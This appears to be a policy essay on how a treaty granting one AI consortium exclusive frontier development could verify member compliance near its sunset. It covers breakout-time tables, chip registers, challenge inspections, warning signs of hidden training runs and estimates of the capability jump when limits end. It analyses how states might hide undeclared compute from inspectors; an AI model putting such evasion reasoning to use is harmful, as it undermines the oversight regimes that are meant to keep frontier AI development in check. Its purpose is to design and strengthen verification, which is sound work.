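The Non-Proliferation Treaty more or less tolerates readiness. It does not ban enrichment, and it obliges the nuclear powers to help others use nuclear technology peacefully. Each government must then guess what its neighbours intend. Whitlark and Mehta note that after the Iran deal left Iran with enrichment plants, Saudi Arabia began to talk of acquiring the same technology. If an AI consortium had no rule on readiness, a member could build up its programme mainly to demand better terms in the talks about what follows the sunset.

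The remaining choice is to permit readiness within limits that every member declares and accepts. This is harder to draft than either of the others, because the drafters must decide in advance which preparations count as ordinary. Its value depends on whether open readiness makes other members feel safer.

### Whether open readiness calms the other members

In 1984 the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell made a version of the optimistic case, proposing that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the means to rebuild them. No state would gain by rearming, since the others would soon do the same. This arrangement is closer to an AI consortium than today's world of armed and unarmed states is, because all the nuclear powers would have given up their weapons and all could rebuild them. Consortium members that could all restart at about the same speed would have less reason to fear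 that one would pull ahead.

In the baseline case of the calendar model, a secret month is worth one month of membership (v is 1), and cheating becomes worthwhile 30 months before the end. If open preparation gave every member half of what a secret programme would have gained, v would fall to 0.5 and cheating would be worthwhile only in the last 5 months. If v fell to 0.4, it would never be worthwhile. But open preparation also makes cheating harder to distinguish from ordinary activity. If the monthly chance of detection fell from 2% to 1% while v fell to 0.5, cheating would again be worthwhile for the last 30 months. Permitting readiness therefore helps only if inspectors can still spot what members leave out of their declarations.

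Argentina and Brazil are a somewhat encouraging precedent. During the Falklands war in 1982, staff at the US National Security Council predicted that a humiliating defeat for Argentina would lead both countries to seek nuclear arsenals. Argentina announced in 1983 that it had enriched uranium, and Brazil developed enrichment too, but neither built a bomb. In 1991 they created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Civilian governments had replaced military rule in both countries by then, so their restraint can't be attributed to openness alone. Whitlark and Mehta also report, from research with Eleonora Mattiacci, that the United States is on average more likely to offer cooperation to latent states with open programmes.

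Critics of Schell's idea thought it would start a race. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz expected states in a disarmed world to hurry to rebuild their weapons, for fear that a rival would exploit a short period as the only armed power. The strategist Herman Kahn called such a contest a "mobilization war", in which the side that mobilised best could dominate the other. Nobody can test either view directly, because no such world has existed. If leads in AI compound, a period of advantage after the sunset would be more valuable than one in nuclear weapons, which would make Waltz's argument stronger for AI.

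Threats to match a rival do not always work either. In 1961 President Gamal Abdel Nasser declared that Egypt would obtain atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Israel is widely believed to have assembled its first bomb by 1967, but Egypt never acquired one. Fuhrmann adds that such a threat does little if the rival is arming against another country. South Korea could not deter North Korea's 2006 nuclear test by promising restraint, because North Korea was mainly worried about the United States.

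Whether disclosure reassures members seems to depend more on the size of the gap in readiness between them than on openness itself. A public list showing that one member could restart in a month and the others in a year would confirm the others' fears. Disclosure without limits on readiness would therefore do little to prevent a race, and might even give governments the figures they needed to persuade their parliaments to pay for one.

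### A sample declaration for the last three years

Fuhrmann advises latent states to avoid work that has no civilian purpose, which is a useful starting point for a list of rules. The declaration below is an original illustration that assumes MacAskill's limit of 10^27 FLOP. It takes effect three years before the earliest possible sunset, since members may not know the exact date. Each government would update its entries every three months.

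| Preparation | Permitted | Forbidden | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buying and using them for ordinary services, with every site above 1,000 H100s (or equivalent) declared | Undeclared sites above that size, and stockpiles larger than normal spares | Chips in use serve a civilian purpose, while a warehouse full of them mainly serves a later surge |
| Orders for chips | Contracts for delivery after the sunset, declared on signing | Early delivery under those contracts | Governments can secure a place in the queue without holding the chips |
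| Data centres and power | New construction, declared a year before opening | Finished halls that stay more than half empty for six months | An idle hall is hard to tell apart from preparation for a breakout |
| Training runs | Up to 10^26 FLOP freely, and up to 10^27 with a month's notice | More than 10^27 in total behind any one model without approval | Members cannot work unseen just below the limit or split a large run into legal pieces |
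| Rehearsals | Tests on up to 10,000 linked chips | Larger training tests without approval, even with dummy data | A full-scale rehearsal is useful mainly for a forbidden run |
| Algorithms and designs | Published research, and private designs if the government deposits a sealed, dated copy | Designs for frontier models with no deposited copy | Inspectors cannot stop people from planning, but they can penalise hidden plans |
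| Researchers | National teams for permitted models and safety work, with their size declared | Recruiting serving consortium staff or using their unpublished methods | Nobody can take know-how back once it has spread |
| Data | Collecting and licensing ordinary data | Mass collection of the consortium's model outputs for training | Distillation moves capability out of the project without the weights |
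| Weights | Each founder's own encrypted part | Complete copies, or another founder's part | One copy would cut breakout time to almost nothing |

The limits on chips and training runs are consistent with each other. An undeclared site with 1,000 H100s, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could complete about 9.5 × 10^25 operations in three years, just short of the level at which a member must give notice. A member that cheated would have to link 11 such sites for all three years to reach 10^27. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need a little over three years to reach that total, so a member that kept to the limit on rehearsals could not finish a forbidden run before the sunset. Newer chips and better algorithms would make all of these figures too generous, and the consortium would have to lower them as it lowered the threshold.

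A member that left permitted work out of its declaration would break the agreement, so inspectors who found an unlisted site could act without first proving its purpose, which is usually the hardest thing to establish. But a complete declaration would not show that a government meant well. Carlson (2022) points out that states seeking nuclear weapons have usually built sensitive plants in secret, but that a state could instead build them openly as part of a civilian programme and turn them to weapons later. A consortium member could likewise declare everything and begin a frontier run on the first day it was legal. The limits would reduce its lead on that day without affecting its wish to race.

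They would not make members equal either. The United States would probably declare many more chips than New Zealand, all of them in ordinary use. A cap on total chips would narrow this gap, but it would also limit the chips available to hospitals, businesses and universities, and the member with the most votes would lose the most.

Forethought's draft treaty rewards countries outside the consortium that respect the compute threshold, but does not require them to report what they are preparing. Members that saw an outsider stockpiling chips would soon ask to be released from their own limits. The simplest remedy is to require the same declaration from non-members as a condition of those rewards.

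## Measuring how fast a member could break out, and detecting it

Limits on preparation help only if the other members can detect a violation while there is still time to act. How much time they have depends on the violator's breakout time, which is how long it needs to reach a forbidden capability. If that is two years, the others have many chances to notice, but if it is two months, the violator may finish before they agree on what they saw.

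### Breakout time in the Iran deal

In the Iran deal, "breakout" covered only one step in making a bomb, enriching enough uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, as roughly enough for one weapon. Producing that much from natural uranium takes a little over 5,000 units of enrichment work. The deal left Iran with 5,060 working centrifuges of its oldest type, each doing slightly less than one unit a year, so they would have needed somewhat more than a year. Starting from the low-enriched uranium that the deal let Iran keep would have cut this to about a year.

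More centrifuges, better centrifuges and a stock of more highly enriched uranium all shorten breakout time. Iran acquired all three after the 2015 nuclear deal broke down, and in 2023 a senior Pentagon official put its breakout time at about 12 days.

Even with the uranium, Iran would have had to build a working device, which could take many more months. An AI breakout estimate can start with the training run, which is the easiest step to calculate.

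### How long a training run takes

The length of a run is the number of operations it needs divided by the number its chips perform each second. The rate assumed earlier, 10^15 useful operations a second for each H100, matches what Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic conditions, in which the chips use fast low-precision arithmetic and run at half their theoretical maximum. A more cautious rate is 4 × 10^14, about 40% of the chip's rated speed in the format their draft uses for counting operations. At this rate, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and would need 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days, to reach MacAskill's limit of 10^27 FLOP, compared with four months at the faster rate. The table gives results for other cases.

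| H100s working together | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 25 seconds | 42 minutes | 29 days |

The first row shows why MIRI caps the number of chips outside monitored sites at the level it does. Sixteen chips can reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, in 18 days. Scher and colleagues are not very worried about this, because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. The same chips would need five years (or two at the faster rate) to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which training is banned, and few groups would keep a secret run going that long. The cap is also too high to affect ordinary people, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

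A separate limit covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and the developers of many had published the weights. Nobody could stop people from running those models, so the draft forbids anyone to use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. Sixteen chips could do that much training in about six months, which makes this the hardest limit to enforce.

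Better algorithms shorten every time in the table. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. If that continued, a model that took 100,000 chips 289 days this year would take 96 days next year, 32 the year after and 11 the year after that. Over the same three years, the time 16 chips need would fall from five years to 67 days, and a single H100 could by then do the work that had taken all 16. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of about seven on its own.

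If a consortium kept doing research, the estimate of breakout time written into its treaty would soon be far too long, so inspectors would have to recalculate it at least every year.

### Adding the other steps

Before training, a member needs chips, a place to run them and people who can train a model. It can work on getting all three at once, so its breakout time is roughly however long the slowest takes, plus the training run.

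Chips are the hardest to obtain from scratch. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. They think that if governments dismantled existing chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. So in practice, breakout time depends on how many chips a member already holds. The draft would therefore let its governing council cap yearly chip production.

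The best figures for construction time are still 4 months for a frontier site and 12 months for a gigawatt site, which Finke took from the research institute Epoch AI. Finke warns that these times could get shorter.

It is harder to estimate how many months a member would need to acquire the know-how. The seven-month gap between American and Chinese models gives a rough idea of how long a capable follower takes to catch up. Few people have this knowledge. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A member whose scientists had worked in the consortium might already have almost all the know-how it needed.

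The next table is an original illustration for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. It assumes the member already owns the chips and has an experienced team, and that engineers need a month to convert a site from serving customers to training models. It also assumes each H100, with its cooling and other equipment, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would supply about 700,000.

| Starting position | Preparation | Training | Breakout time |
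|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 chips serving customers | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months |
| 100,000 chips serving customers | 1 month | 9.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 100,000 chips and a new site to build | 4 months | 9.5 months | 13.5 months |
| 700,000 chips and a gigawatt site to build | 12 months | 1.4 months | 13.4 months |

The last two members finish at about the same time, although one spends three times as long on construction. Its larger site makes up the delay by training faster, but is much easier to spot. A seven-month gap in know-how would add three months to the third row and nothing to the fourth, because the team could catch up during construction. It would lengthen the first row's breakout from two months to eight. For a member with many chips, experienced people therefore do the most to shorten a breakout.

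These times determine how quickly the other members must detect a breach. If they need three months to respond to a confirmed breach, they would have to notice the member in the third row within 10.5 months to stop it. With the 2% monthly chance of detection in the calendar model's baseline case, they would succeed only 19% of the time. For a 90% chance of success, inspectors would need a monthly chance of about 20%. Against the member in the first row, even immediate detection would come too late, and only physical limits on the chips would help. Scher and colleagues note that training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could let a site serve customers but not train a large model.

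### What inspectors would have to work with

The draft's first tool is an inventory. Within 120 days, each country would move every set of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, into declared sites. It would give the coalition's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the site where owners install them, so that a missing batch would show up as a gap in the records.

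Inspectors would check what the chips at declared sites were doing. They could use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, ask operators to declare their workloads, and rerun some of those workloads to see whether the results matched. If the technical body could not be confident about a site, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Undeclared sites are harder to detect, especially small ones. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence services could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Given the training times, a high compute threshold is therefore much easier to enforce than a low one. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could pass MIRI's 10^24 limit in a month, whereas one with 10,000 would need eight years to pass MacAskill's 10^27. This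 advantage of the higher limit has no bearing on whether models of that size are safe.

Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, a procedure modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, which is enough to confirm a suspicion but too few to search a whole country. If inspectors had 83 candidate buildings and chose among them at random, their chance of visiting the right one would be about 2% a month. With ten candidates, they could visit them all in six months.

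The more serious weakness is that every challenge inspection needs the unanimous approval of the executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own verification programmes and giving them everything the technical body learns. A consortium could instead let a qualified majority order an inspection without the vote of the member being inspected.

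A secret project's staff may be more likely to give it away than its buildings. Scher and colleagues propose that members offer asylum and safe travel to whistleblowers and their families, and treat as void any contract terms that forbid such reporting, including non-disclosure clauses. If a secret project employed 150 people, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in any month, the monthly chance that at least one did so would be 14%, seven times the baseline. This assumes that they act independently, but colleagues who fear the same police do not. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, and how outsiders uncovered it only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

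As its last tool, the draft would have American and Chinese officials interview people who used to work on restricted topics. The researcher's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. The officials would also place auditors in high-risk organisations and track where former AI researchers work. An online version of the draft, *Article IX*, goes further by giving the interviews to an international agency and adding researchers' whereabouts to what it could monitor. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could abuse such powers, but they think an unrestricted race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny.

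### Warning signs as the sunset approaches

In the monopoly's last two or three years, a consortium's inspectors should expect most indicators of preparation to rise, even if every member is honest. The table lists a lawful explanation for each indicator and the further evidence that would point to a breach.

| Sign | Lawful explanation | Evidence that points to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases grow faster than AI services do | Companies expect more customers | Chips leave a factory and never appear on a register |
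| New power stations, grid connections and cooling plants | Members are getting ready for the sunset | A site declared idle draws heavy power |
| Faster connections between chips | Larger permitted models need them | A site declared as serving customers has the network of a training site |
| More training runs just under the threshold | Developers want the best legal model | A developer stops reporting the size of its runs |
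| Researchers come home and publish less | Consortium contracts are ending | Well-known specialists have no declared employer |
| More disputes about inspectors' access | Companies are guarding trade secrets | Delays gather at one site where other signs have also appeared |

Each sign of cheating becomes less informative as it becomes more common among honest members. Suppose that 5% of members are cheating, and that a given sign appears in 80% of cheaters and 10% of honest members. A member showing the sign then has about a 30% chance of being a cheater. Near the sunset, lawful preparation might make the same sign appear in 60% of honest members, which would reduce that chance to below 7%. Even if twice as many members were cheating by then, it would be only 13%.

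Inspectors would therefore do better to look for contradictions, such as a site missing from a member's declaration, than for activity. Evidence from several independent sources is also stronger than a sharp rise in one. If a site drew too much power, had an unexpected network and employed undeclared people, it would be lawful only if there were a lawful explanation for all three.

Whistleblowers may also become less useful. An engineer might accept exile to expose work that could end in disaster, but hesitate if the work will be legal in eight months. A treaty could counter this by keeping asylum and legal protection available for several years after the sunset, and by making clear that breaches during the exclusive phase remain punishable. The second measure would also raise the lasting penalty that deters cheating in the calendar model.

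### Why stronger monitoring can frighten the state it covers

Governments often refuse more inspectors and wider access, even though detection this weak gives nervous members a reason to want them. Coe and Vaynman explain that inspectors who come to look for banned weapons also learn about the permitted ones, and sometimes about how to attack the site.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. An agreement between them has to meet two conditions. Under the transparency requirement, the watching state must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state is better off complying. Under the security requirement, what the watching state learns must not help it so much in a war or an arms race that it would rather use the information than keep the agreement. The two states cannot reach an agreement if the least monitoring that meets the transparency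 requirement is more than the security requirement allows.

Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the first condition holds when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is what both sides together would lose if the agreement broke down, and therefore the most the agreement can offer as a reward for complying. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than after being caught, and k is the cost of one period's work. With invented values of 10 for S, 30 for G and 1 for k, τ has to be at least 11% if λ is 10%, and at least 37.5% if λ is 20%. A member with a shorter breakout time has a higher λ, and in this example doubling λ more than triples the chance of detection needed to reassure its partners.

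In the model, agreements fail because inspections reveal more than whether a state is cheating. If they revealed only that, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting cheating was, because the states could raise the level of monitoring.

Iraq is the starkest case that Coe and Vaynman examine. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. A consortium's members could make the same mistake if one of them closed a site for reasons unrelated to AI.

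Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. They thought that spies and newspapers would reveal a large warship under construction, so no country had to admit inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspections, because a civilian factory could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain refused inspections, partly because it feared they would reveal how small its military stocks had become. Documents from the period are good evidence of what officials believed, but the officials were too confident about ships. American intelligence misjudged the size of the Yamato until 1944, although Japan began building that ship only after the limits had lapsed.

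A large data centre is hard to hide, but its use can easily change. Satellites can show that it exists but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. To find out, inspectors have to go inside, and the building may also hold military data, companies' secrets or a government's own models. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma, in which states want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

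A register of chips would also serve as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues regard this partly as a strength, since members could more easily disable chips gathered in a few known places if their owner broke out. A government that feared an attack would see that as a reason not to sign. To limit the exposure, their draft allows more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. It also forbids inspectors from removing storage devices or data from training sites.

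The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles suggests a better approach. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, with a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. A comparable device at a data centre might measure traffic between chips and report only whether the traffic was consistent with training. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspectorate, although the CIA's conduct in Iraq shows why a government might not trust one.

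The trade-off gets worse near the end of an exclusive phase. Inspectors' knowledge of a site's layout and defences stays useful after the agreement that restrained its use has lapsed, so a visit in the last month could harm the host more than one in the first year. Shorter breakout times also mean that the other members need more monitoring. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that rivals accept intrusive monitoring mainly when they are unsure of each other's intentions. Rivals already convinced that the other side will cheat tend not to sign agreements. Members may have reached that point by the final year, so they should agree on that year's inspections, and install the sensors that could replace some visits, when they sign the treaty.

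## Estimating the jump in capability when development reopens

How hard a government prepares for the sunset will depend partly on the capability overhang, meaning how much better its first unrestricted model could be than the best one it could legally train the day before. Zach Stein-Perlman writes in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, that an overhang exists to the extent that leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules let them.

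An exclusive project creates two gaps. The first, the reopening jump, is between the models that outsiders run and those they could build at once if the limit disappeared. Outsiders are everyone except the consortium, including its members' national programmes. They can close this gap by training larger models, which takes weeks or months if their chips are ready. The second gap, the consortium's lead, is between the project's internal models and everyone else's. It lasts until outsiders obtain the consortium's weights or methods, or repeat its work. A pause that binds every developer creates only a reopening jump, and most of the debate about overhang has concerned such pauses.

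### The basic calculation

Suppose the treaty keeps outside models at the same level of capability for T years. Chips improve meanwhile, so that each year a dollar buys h times as much computation. Better algorithms and training data also cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of a each year. For the same budget, the first training run after the sunset is then worth this many times as much as a run on the day the treaty began:

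jump = (h × a)^T

At an assumed improvement of 1.4x a year, hardware alone gives a gain of 1.4^5, or about 5x, over five years. The assumed rate is close to the long-run growth of 36% a year in AI chip speed that Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. If algorithms also improve by 3x a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, the combined gain is 4.2^5, or about 1,300x.

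Capability grows roughly with the logarithm of training computation, so a jump of 1,300x does not make a model 1,300 times more capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. On that scale, ten times as much training computation adds about 0.4 points, so a jump of 1,300x adds about 1.2. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Outsiders would therefore gain slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, possibly in one training run.

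### Replacing the assumed rates with newer estimates

Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it would rise about 7x over five years, with a range of 5x to 13x. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The jump would therefore be larger if the monopoly ended just after such a change than if it ended just before.

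The algorithmic figure matters far more and is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at 2x to 6x a year. Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra computation improves capability when the training method stays the same. They then attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate is 6x a year, but the estimates from the three families were 4x, 5x and 20x, and the full range runs from 1x to 50x.

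MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher estimates. Its author, Aaron Scher, also co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement. For each of a dozen levels of capability, he tracked the least computation any model had used to reach it and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was 16x a year and a weighted average was about 60x, although individual levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x. Scher now expects about 20x in the next year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. He had previously believed the 3x figure, which covers only the first stage of training. At 20x, a model that takes 289 days to train on 100,000 chips today would take about two weeks on the same chips a year later.

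A commenter on the full post argued that two models trained with unusually large amounts of computation, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. Scher removed both and still got 16x and 44x. The commenter also noted that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, which would exaggerate progress.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these estimates and settles on 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. It also shows how easily extrapolating from a few points can mislead. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the computation. Continuing at that rate for a year would mean an improvement of more than 200 million times.

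The next table assumes five years of restriction and uses Epoch's 1.49x for hardware. Its last column, an original calculation, converts each jump into years of ordinary progress. The calculation assumes that without a treaty the largest training runs would keep growing 5x a year, the recent trend according to the Safety Report, while algorithms improved at the rate in the first column.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Jump after five years | Years of ordinary progress |
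|---|---|---|
| 2x | 235x | 2.4 |
| 3x | 1,800x | 2.8 |
| 6x | 57,000x | 3.2 |
| 10x | 730,000x | 3.5 |
| 16x | 7.7 million x | 3.6 |
| 60x | 5.7 billion x | 3.9 |

Estimates of the jump vary by a factor of more than 20 million, but the amount of progress that outsiders would skip varies only from 2.4 to 3.9 years. Faster algorithmic progress makes the jump larger, but it would also have sped up the race that the treaty prevented. A government could therefore plan for a jump worth roughly three years of progress without knowing which estimate is right, provided outsiders could use all of it at once.

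Scher's higher figures may not suit a closed project. They measure how quickly the computation followers need to match a capability falls once somebody else has reached it. He suggests that followers may improve faster than leaders because they can train on a leading model's outputs and know that the result is possible. If the consortium kept its models internal, outsiders would mostly lose the ability to train on their outputs. Estimates between 3x and 10x then seem more suitable. Scher's higher figures would apply if the public could use the project's models or if somebody leaked them.

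All the rates come from years in which people did most of the research. By the end of MacAskill's monopoly, AI systems might be doing it. The Epoch newsletter gives only about a 15% chance that this would improve algorithms 100,000-fold in a single year, which would equal five years of progress at 10x a year.

### Why outside research matters more than chips

In the baseline case, a treaty that stopped chips from improving but left outside research alone would still end with a jump of 243x, compared with about 5x for one that stopped outside research but let chips improve.

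The difference shrinks if budgets grow too. The formula holds spending constant, but a government in a hurry could move chips from serving customers to training. By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A tenth of that stock, if engineers could link it, would finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 19 days at the cautious rate used earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and notes that much of it lies outside the leading companies. Epoch AI later estimated that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. At that rate, the hardware term would contribute about 98x over five years, which is still less than the 243x from algorithms at 3x a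 year and far less than the 7,800x at 6x a year.

Restricting research is also much harder than counting chips. Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite pause* that algorithmic progress comes mostly from small-scale work, such as laboratory experiments and published ideas. He thinks halting it would probably require worldwide monitoring and a police force to suppress what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

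A compute threshold might slow outside research without any rule on research itself, because some improvements help more in larger training runs. The Epoch newsletter describes an experiment in which the transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The experiment's largest runs used only about 10^18 operations, so extrapolations to modern scales are uncertain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* puts the transformer's advantage at 10 to 50 times in large runs. If many discoveries are like this, developers limited to small runs will make fewer of them, and won't get the full benefit of those they do make until the limit ends. A low threshold could then slow outside progress and still leave a sharp rise at the sunset.

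The size of the jump also depends on whether the compute threshold is fixed or falling. If it stays at 10^27 FLOP, five years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year give a legal run 243 times its original effective compute, and the sunset adds only the 5x to 7x from chips. If the consortium lowers the threshold to hold outside capability constant, the limit falls to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP after five years, and the whole 1,300x gain is still unused at the sunset. MAGIC's falling threshold would be closer to this second case. A stricter monopoly therefore keeps outsiders further behind the frontier and leads to a larger jump when it ends.

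### Whether outsiders could make the whole jump

Opponents of a general pause often cite the jump in capability as a reason against one. Safety researchers learn by testing each generation of models and using it to check the next. If a pause ends suddenly, several generations could arrive almost together, and researchers would lose that chance. Opponents accept that a gradual end would help, but doubt that governments would manage one during a political fight.

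Some estimates are too high. One calculation for a three-year pause multiplies 64x from chips, 64x from algorithms and 8x from larger budgets, for a total of about 32,000x. At Epoch's rate, chips would contribute only 3.3x. Combining that with algorithms at 6x a year and the same 8x for budgets would give a total of about 5,700x.

Defenders of a pause reply that it would reduce demand for the inputs to AI progress. Chip companies would invest less, fewer people would enter the field, and supporting infrastructure would be built more slowly. Several of these shortages would have to be fixed one after another, so developers might take about as long to use up the overhang as they would have taken to make the same progress without a pause. Critics answer that chips are also used for video games and existing AI products, so a limit on only the largest training runs would leave most of the demand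 in place.

Stein-Perlman compares two simple models. In one, developers return at once to where they would have been without the restriction. In the other, they resume at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the restriction. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where. A developer would do better at a run of 10^28 FLOP if it had already completed one of 10^27, and more capable AI brings in money, staff, data and research tools that speed up the next model. A general pause interrupts all of this, which makes a full return less likely.

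Past pauses in other technologies offer little evidence for a large jump. Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by unusually fast growth as developers used better inputs. Only the land speed record came close. It barely moved between 1939 and 1963, then rose very quickly for two years once drivers put jet engines in cars, but it did not quite return to its earlier trend. Progress in optical cables did return to trend after a pause, but technical difficulties caused that pause, not a ban. Alcohol consumption in the United States was lower after Prohibition than before it. Warship building after the naval treaties lapsed is another possible example, but the tonnage records are unreliable and the approach of war explains much of the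 growth.

Heninger gives three reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments usually extend temporary bans or replace them with strict rules, just as American scientists replaced their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. Bans also end the excitement that attracts investors and talented people. Makers of an input invest less in it when a large customer disappears.

An exclusive project weakens the last two reasons. It would keep buying advanced chips, and members would keep buying others for permitted services. It would also employ experienced researchers and show everybody what larger models could do, so investors and students would have little reason to lose interest. Staff returning from the project could bring national teams some of the experience that Stein-Perlman thinks a paused industry would lack. Whether Heninger's first reason applies depends on the treaty, because a fixed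 expiry date is harder to extend than an ordinary regulation if every member must consent.

His one near-example resembles a consortium more than a pause. Jet engines kept improving for military aircraft, but private buyers could rarely get them until after 1958. Drivers then took about five years to break the record with one, which suggests that access alone does not produce an immediate jump. But few people spent much money on record-breaking cars, whereas governments would spend heavily on AI. None of these arguments settles how much of the jump outsiders could make after years in which one project never stopped.

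### How the expected jump encourages early preparation

In the baseline case, the jump equals about 32 months of ordinary progress. A member with its chips, staff and model design ready could make most of it soon after the sunset. A member that still had to build a data centre would remain near the old limit for months. During that time the prepared member could be up to 32 months ahead, more than four times Finke's estimate of the American lead over China. Without an overhang, preparing a few months early would give a lead of only a few months.

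In the calendar model, the expected jump raises v, the value of a month of head start. Suppose it raises v from 1 to 1.5 months of membership, while detection stays at 2% a month and the lasting penalty is still worth 20 months. Ignoring any cap for lead time, cheating is then worthwhile from 55 months before the end instead of 30. The penalty would have to be worth 75 months of membership instead of 50 to deter cheating completely.

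Preparation can also make the jump larger. The main reasons to expect a slow return are shortages of chips, staff and experience, and a government that expects a large jump will spend the monopoly's last years removing those shortages. If every member does this, the jump will be closer to the formula's figure than if they had all expected a small one.

Barnett expects the prospect of a jump to affect the end date as well. The jump grows the longer a restriction lasts, and people who see it coming may keep extending the restriction or lift it only very slowly. Germany's three-month suspension of nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident, for example, became part of a plan to abandon it altogether. A consortium member that expected the others to refuse to reopen development would have less reason to wait for the sunset and more reason to leave or cheat before it.

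The consortium's lead also tempts members to steal from it. Suppose the project makes its training runs 5x larger each year while its algorithms improve 3x a year. After five years, its effective compute is about 760,000x what it was at the start. Outsiders with equally good algorithms could reach 1,300x at once and would still be about 580x behind, or 2.3 years of progress at 15x a year. A member could do far better by copying the project's weights than by preparing its own chips, so inspectors should expect theft and recruitment to become more attractive as the end approaches. If the project had used its freedom from competition to go more slowly, making its runs only 2x larger each year, outsiders would be about 6x behind after their jump.

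### Raising the outside limit in steps

Stein-Perlman advises anyone who designs a ceiling on training to decide early how it will end, and prefers one that rises gradually to one that expires. A consortium could hold outside models at a constant capability for three years, then raise the limit every three months for the last two. To use up a jump of 1,300x, each of the eight increases would have to be about 2.5x. At Epoch's hardware rate and Ho and colleagues' algorithmic rate, the jump would be larger and each increase would have to be about 4x. In the baseline case, a member that alone was ready for an increase would gain at most four months of ordinary progress, instead of 32.

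Smaller steps would also let researchers test each generation of outside models before the next increase, and the consortium could postpone that increase if a test went badly. But members that expected frequent postponements would start to doubt the schedule, so the treaty should specify which test results would justify a postponement.

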